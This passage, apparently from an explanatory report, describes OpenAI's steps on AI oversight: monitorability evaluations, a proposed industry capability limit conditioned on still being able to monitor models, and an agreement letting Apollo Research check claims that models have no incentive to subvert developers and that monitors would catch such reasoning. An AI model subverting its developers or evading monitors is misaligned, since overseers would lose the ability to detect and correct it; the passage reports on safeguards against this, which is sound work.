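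OpenAI has since moved some way in that direction. It evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared capability limits for the industry. To cross the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

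In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models and training from the inside, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims Apollo will assess, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.
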